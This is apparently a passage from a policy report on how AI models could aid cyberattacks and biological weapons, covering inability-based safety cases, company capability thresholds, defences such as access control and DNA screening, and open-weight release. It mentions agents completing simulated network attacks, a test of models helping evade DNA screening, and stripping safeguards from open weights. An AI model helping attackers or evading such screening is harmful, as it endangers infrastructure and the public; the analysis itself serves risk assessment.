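The opposite mistake is to treat a stage that models don't help with as permanent protection. Suppose three barriers each stop 90% of attackers. If the barriers were independent, one attacker in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 2% of attackers have an insider who can get them past all three, at least one in 50 will succeed, even though each barrier on its own still stops 90%. A laptop stolen from a contractor can have the same effect, because it may contain passwords, plant diagrams and a remote connection.

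Some actors already have the laboratory skills that others lack. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* recommends considering how much tacit knowledge a particular group already has. A lack of laboratory skill would not have hindered the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

Barriers can also disappear quickly. In March 2026 it was still fair to write in a threat model that no AI model had finished the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, but one finished it a month later.

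### Safety cases that argue from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. It is one way of making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and railway companies have used safety cases for years.

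Goemans and colleagues show how an inability argument for cyberattacks could work:

1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It breaks the claim down into risk models, each with an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one of them, a technical non-expert attacks critical infrastructure with the effectiveness of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
3. It concentrates on the easiest of these, on the assumption that a model which can't help there won't help with anything harder.
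4. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills the attack needs.
5. It shows that attackers with the model don't perform as well on these tasks as attackers one tier above them.

This covers only known types of attack. For new ones, the developer has to monitor what happens after release and promise to revise the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a checklist of ways such an argument can fail. For example, the developer may cite a test designed on the assumption that AI lacks the ability in question, or overlook attackers who are getting better.

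Comparing tiers also misses an important kind of uplift, which is more attacks at the same level of skill. The invented affiliate's agents did not make him more skilled, and his success rate fell, so a test of whether he had moved up a tier would show no uplift. But the harm from his ordinary attacks rose by a factor of 2.4. An inability argument about skill therefore needs a separate argument about the number of attacks.

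In cyber, the argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the highest level in its safety policy. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that attackers will still fail for some other reason. The second argument depends on water utilities and hospitals, which the developer doesn't control.

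### What the companies' thresholds measure

The companies' policies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's biological thresholds and High cyber threshold below come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and its Critical cyber threshold uses OpenAI's wording from August 2026.

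| | Biology: people with limited skills or resources | Biology: experts or well-funded teams | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to produce and use known types of weapon | A well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | No separate threshold |
| Google | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
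| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats | Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the work without people | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal, or finds and exploits unknown flaws in many such systems |

Anthropic and OpenAI use "end-to-end" differently. In Anthropic's policy, a team uses the model to get from design to deployment and people still do much of the work, whereas in OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, the model devises and carries out the whole attack itself. "Novice" can mislead too, because Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science or engineering degree and OpenAI's definition also assumes some relevant training, while many people in the laboratory trials had less.

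Google's wording is closest to the formula for expected harm because it refers to the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. That is the right quantity, but it is hard to test. In practice, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* concentrates on how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks, and a lower cost leads to more harm only if cost was holding attackers back. OpenAI's Critical threshold is easier to test, since a model either completes such an attack or doesn't, but it leaves out who would use the model and how often.

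Only OpenAI's High cyber threshold refers directly to scaling up attacks, which is how the affiliate did more harm. Policies that focus on the severity of each attack could miss him. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a proposed US law that would block models that threaten more than $1 billion of harm, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the $1 billion limit applies to a single incident, the affiliate's ordinary attacks would fall far below it, but thirty affiliates like him would add about that much harm a year.

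The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Google's policy defines the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable, and requires a safety case before the public release of a model that reaches a critical level. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

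Developers have often had to act without knowing whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its lower weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. Google uses a separate alert threshold to warn that a model is approaching a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level.

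### Defending the stages that models do not supply

When AI models make it easier to write code and do skilled work inside a network, defending the stages that a model still can't do for attackers becomes more valuable. Many of the measures that protect those stages are old.

Access control has become more useful against criminals like the affiliate, who now depends on a steady supply of footholds. Changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity would have blocked the way in at many Polish energy sites, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. Network separation makes it harder to get from an office computer to a pump, but it can be difficult to add to an old plant. John Strand, who owns a security company, says operators can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered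 attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). A plant with such systems has to rely more on its ability to recover.

Running a plant by hand can more than cancel the uplift from AI. If better manual procedures cut the chance of a lasting effect in the state team's attack from 0.5 to 0.1, an operation's chance of success would fall from 1.6% to about 0.3%, well below the 1% it had before AI. Manual operation could improve a lot, since only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey cited by The IT Nerd thought their organisation could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. Most recorded industrial attacks lasted only hours, though, so even a shorter period would often be enough.

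Pressing victims not to pay targets the weakest stage of the ransomware business, but it may not stop attackers whose costs are very low. A foothold cost $439 on average in 2026, and the median agent run against the hardest simulated network cost $168. If 40% of attacks succeed and each victim who pays hands over the 2024 median of about $155,000, attackers would break even when about 1% of successfully attacked victims paid. The real break-even share is higher because this estimate leaves out servers, wages and laundering. Refusing to pay still leaves gangs with less money for staff, but hospitals and factories can't rely on it alone for protection.

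For biology, DNA synthesis screening controls access. Companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. A model's advice can't replace material that a company refuses to supply, but screening works best when all suppliers do it, and it does little to stop people who already have authorised access to a dangerous agent. Developers also can't assume that AI won't help people evade screening. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included one on evading it.

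*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that export controls on equipment and materials raise prices and also create technical problems. A secret programme has to buy from several sources, and the parts don't work well together, so it needs further research to make them fit. The article recommends helping countries with weak export controls to improve them, and adding on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The mere threat of an inspection has made programmes stop work, move equipment or destroy material. These measures work better against a large programme than against a small group that needs little equipment, and they do nothing against hackers.

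### For and against limiting the models

The alternative is to stop attackers from getting AI help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is defending his own company's approach. But his point has some force for AI agents, which can do many stages of an attack. A refusal affects all those stages at once, while thousands of water utilities would each have to fix their own networks.

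One objection to limits is that they also hinder people who use models to find and repair flaws. Developers try to avoid this by giving approved security teams a version that refuses fewer requests. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* raises another objection, that regulators may act on fear instead of evidence.

The most serious objection is that the limits don't last. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. A full attempt on the institute's simulated company network also cost less with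 the open models, between $1 and $46 compared with about $85 for the closed ones.

The lag depends on what you measure. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, and the UK institute examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release in July (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 finished the company network in one of ten attempts, less than four months after any model had first done so, but on average it reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious result, while the best models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. An attacker who can tolerate frequent failures therefore gets useful help sooner than one who needs a reliable agent.

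If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models able to beat the institute's hardest network would appear by about the middle of 2027. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Even so, a delay of months is short for industrial systems, where, as Smeets pointed out, fixes are slow to arrive and slow to install. Safeguards on closed models can give software companies time to repair a flaw, but many plants won't be ready before open models make those safeguards irrelevant.

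Developers also face a collective action problem. Google's policy lets it consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less protected, in which case its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for each release, but every company can make the same argument while the total risk grows. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when its own contribution is small. It also says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one company paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

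The institute measured the lag only for cyber and says its results can't be extended to other abilities. The argument for limits could be stronger in biology, although the evidence of uplift there is weaker. Google's policy notes that automated defences and social adaptation may reduce the harm from a stolen model that is good at hacking, but that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. A few months' delay is therefore less useful in biology if defenders can't use it to prepare, and releasing a dangerous model's parameters would be a more serious mistake.
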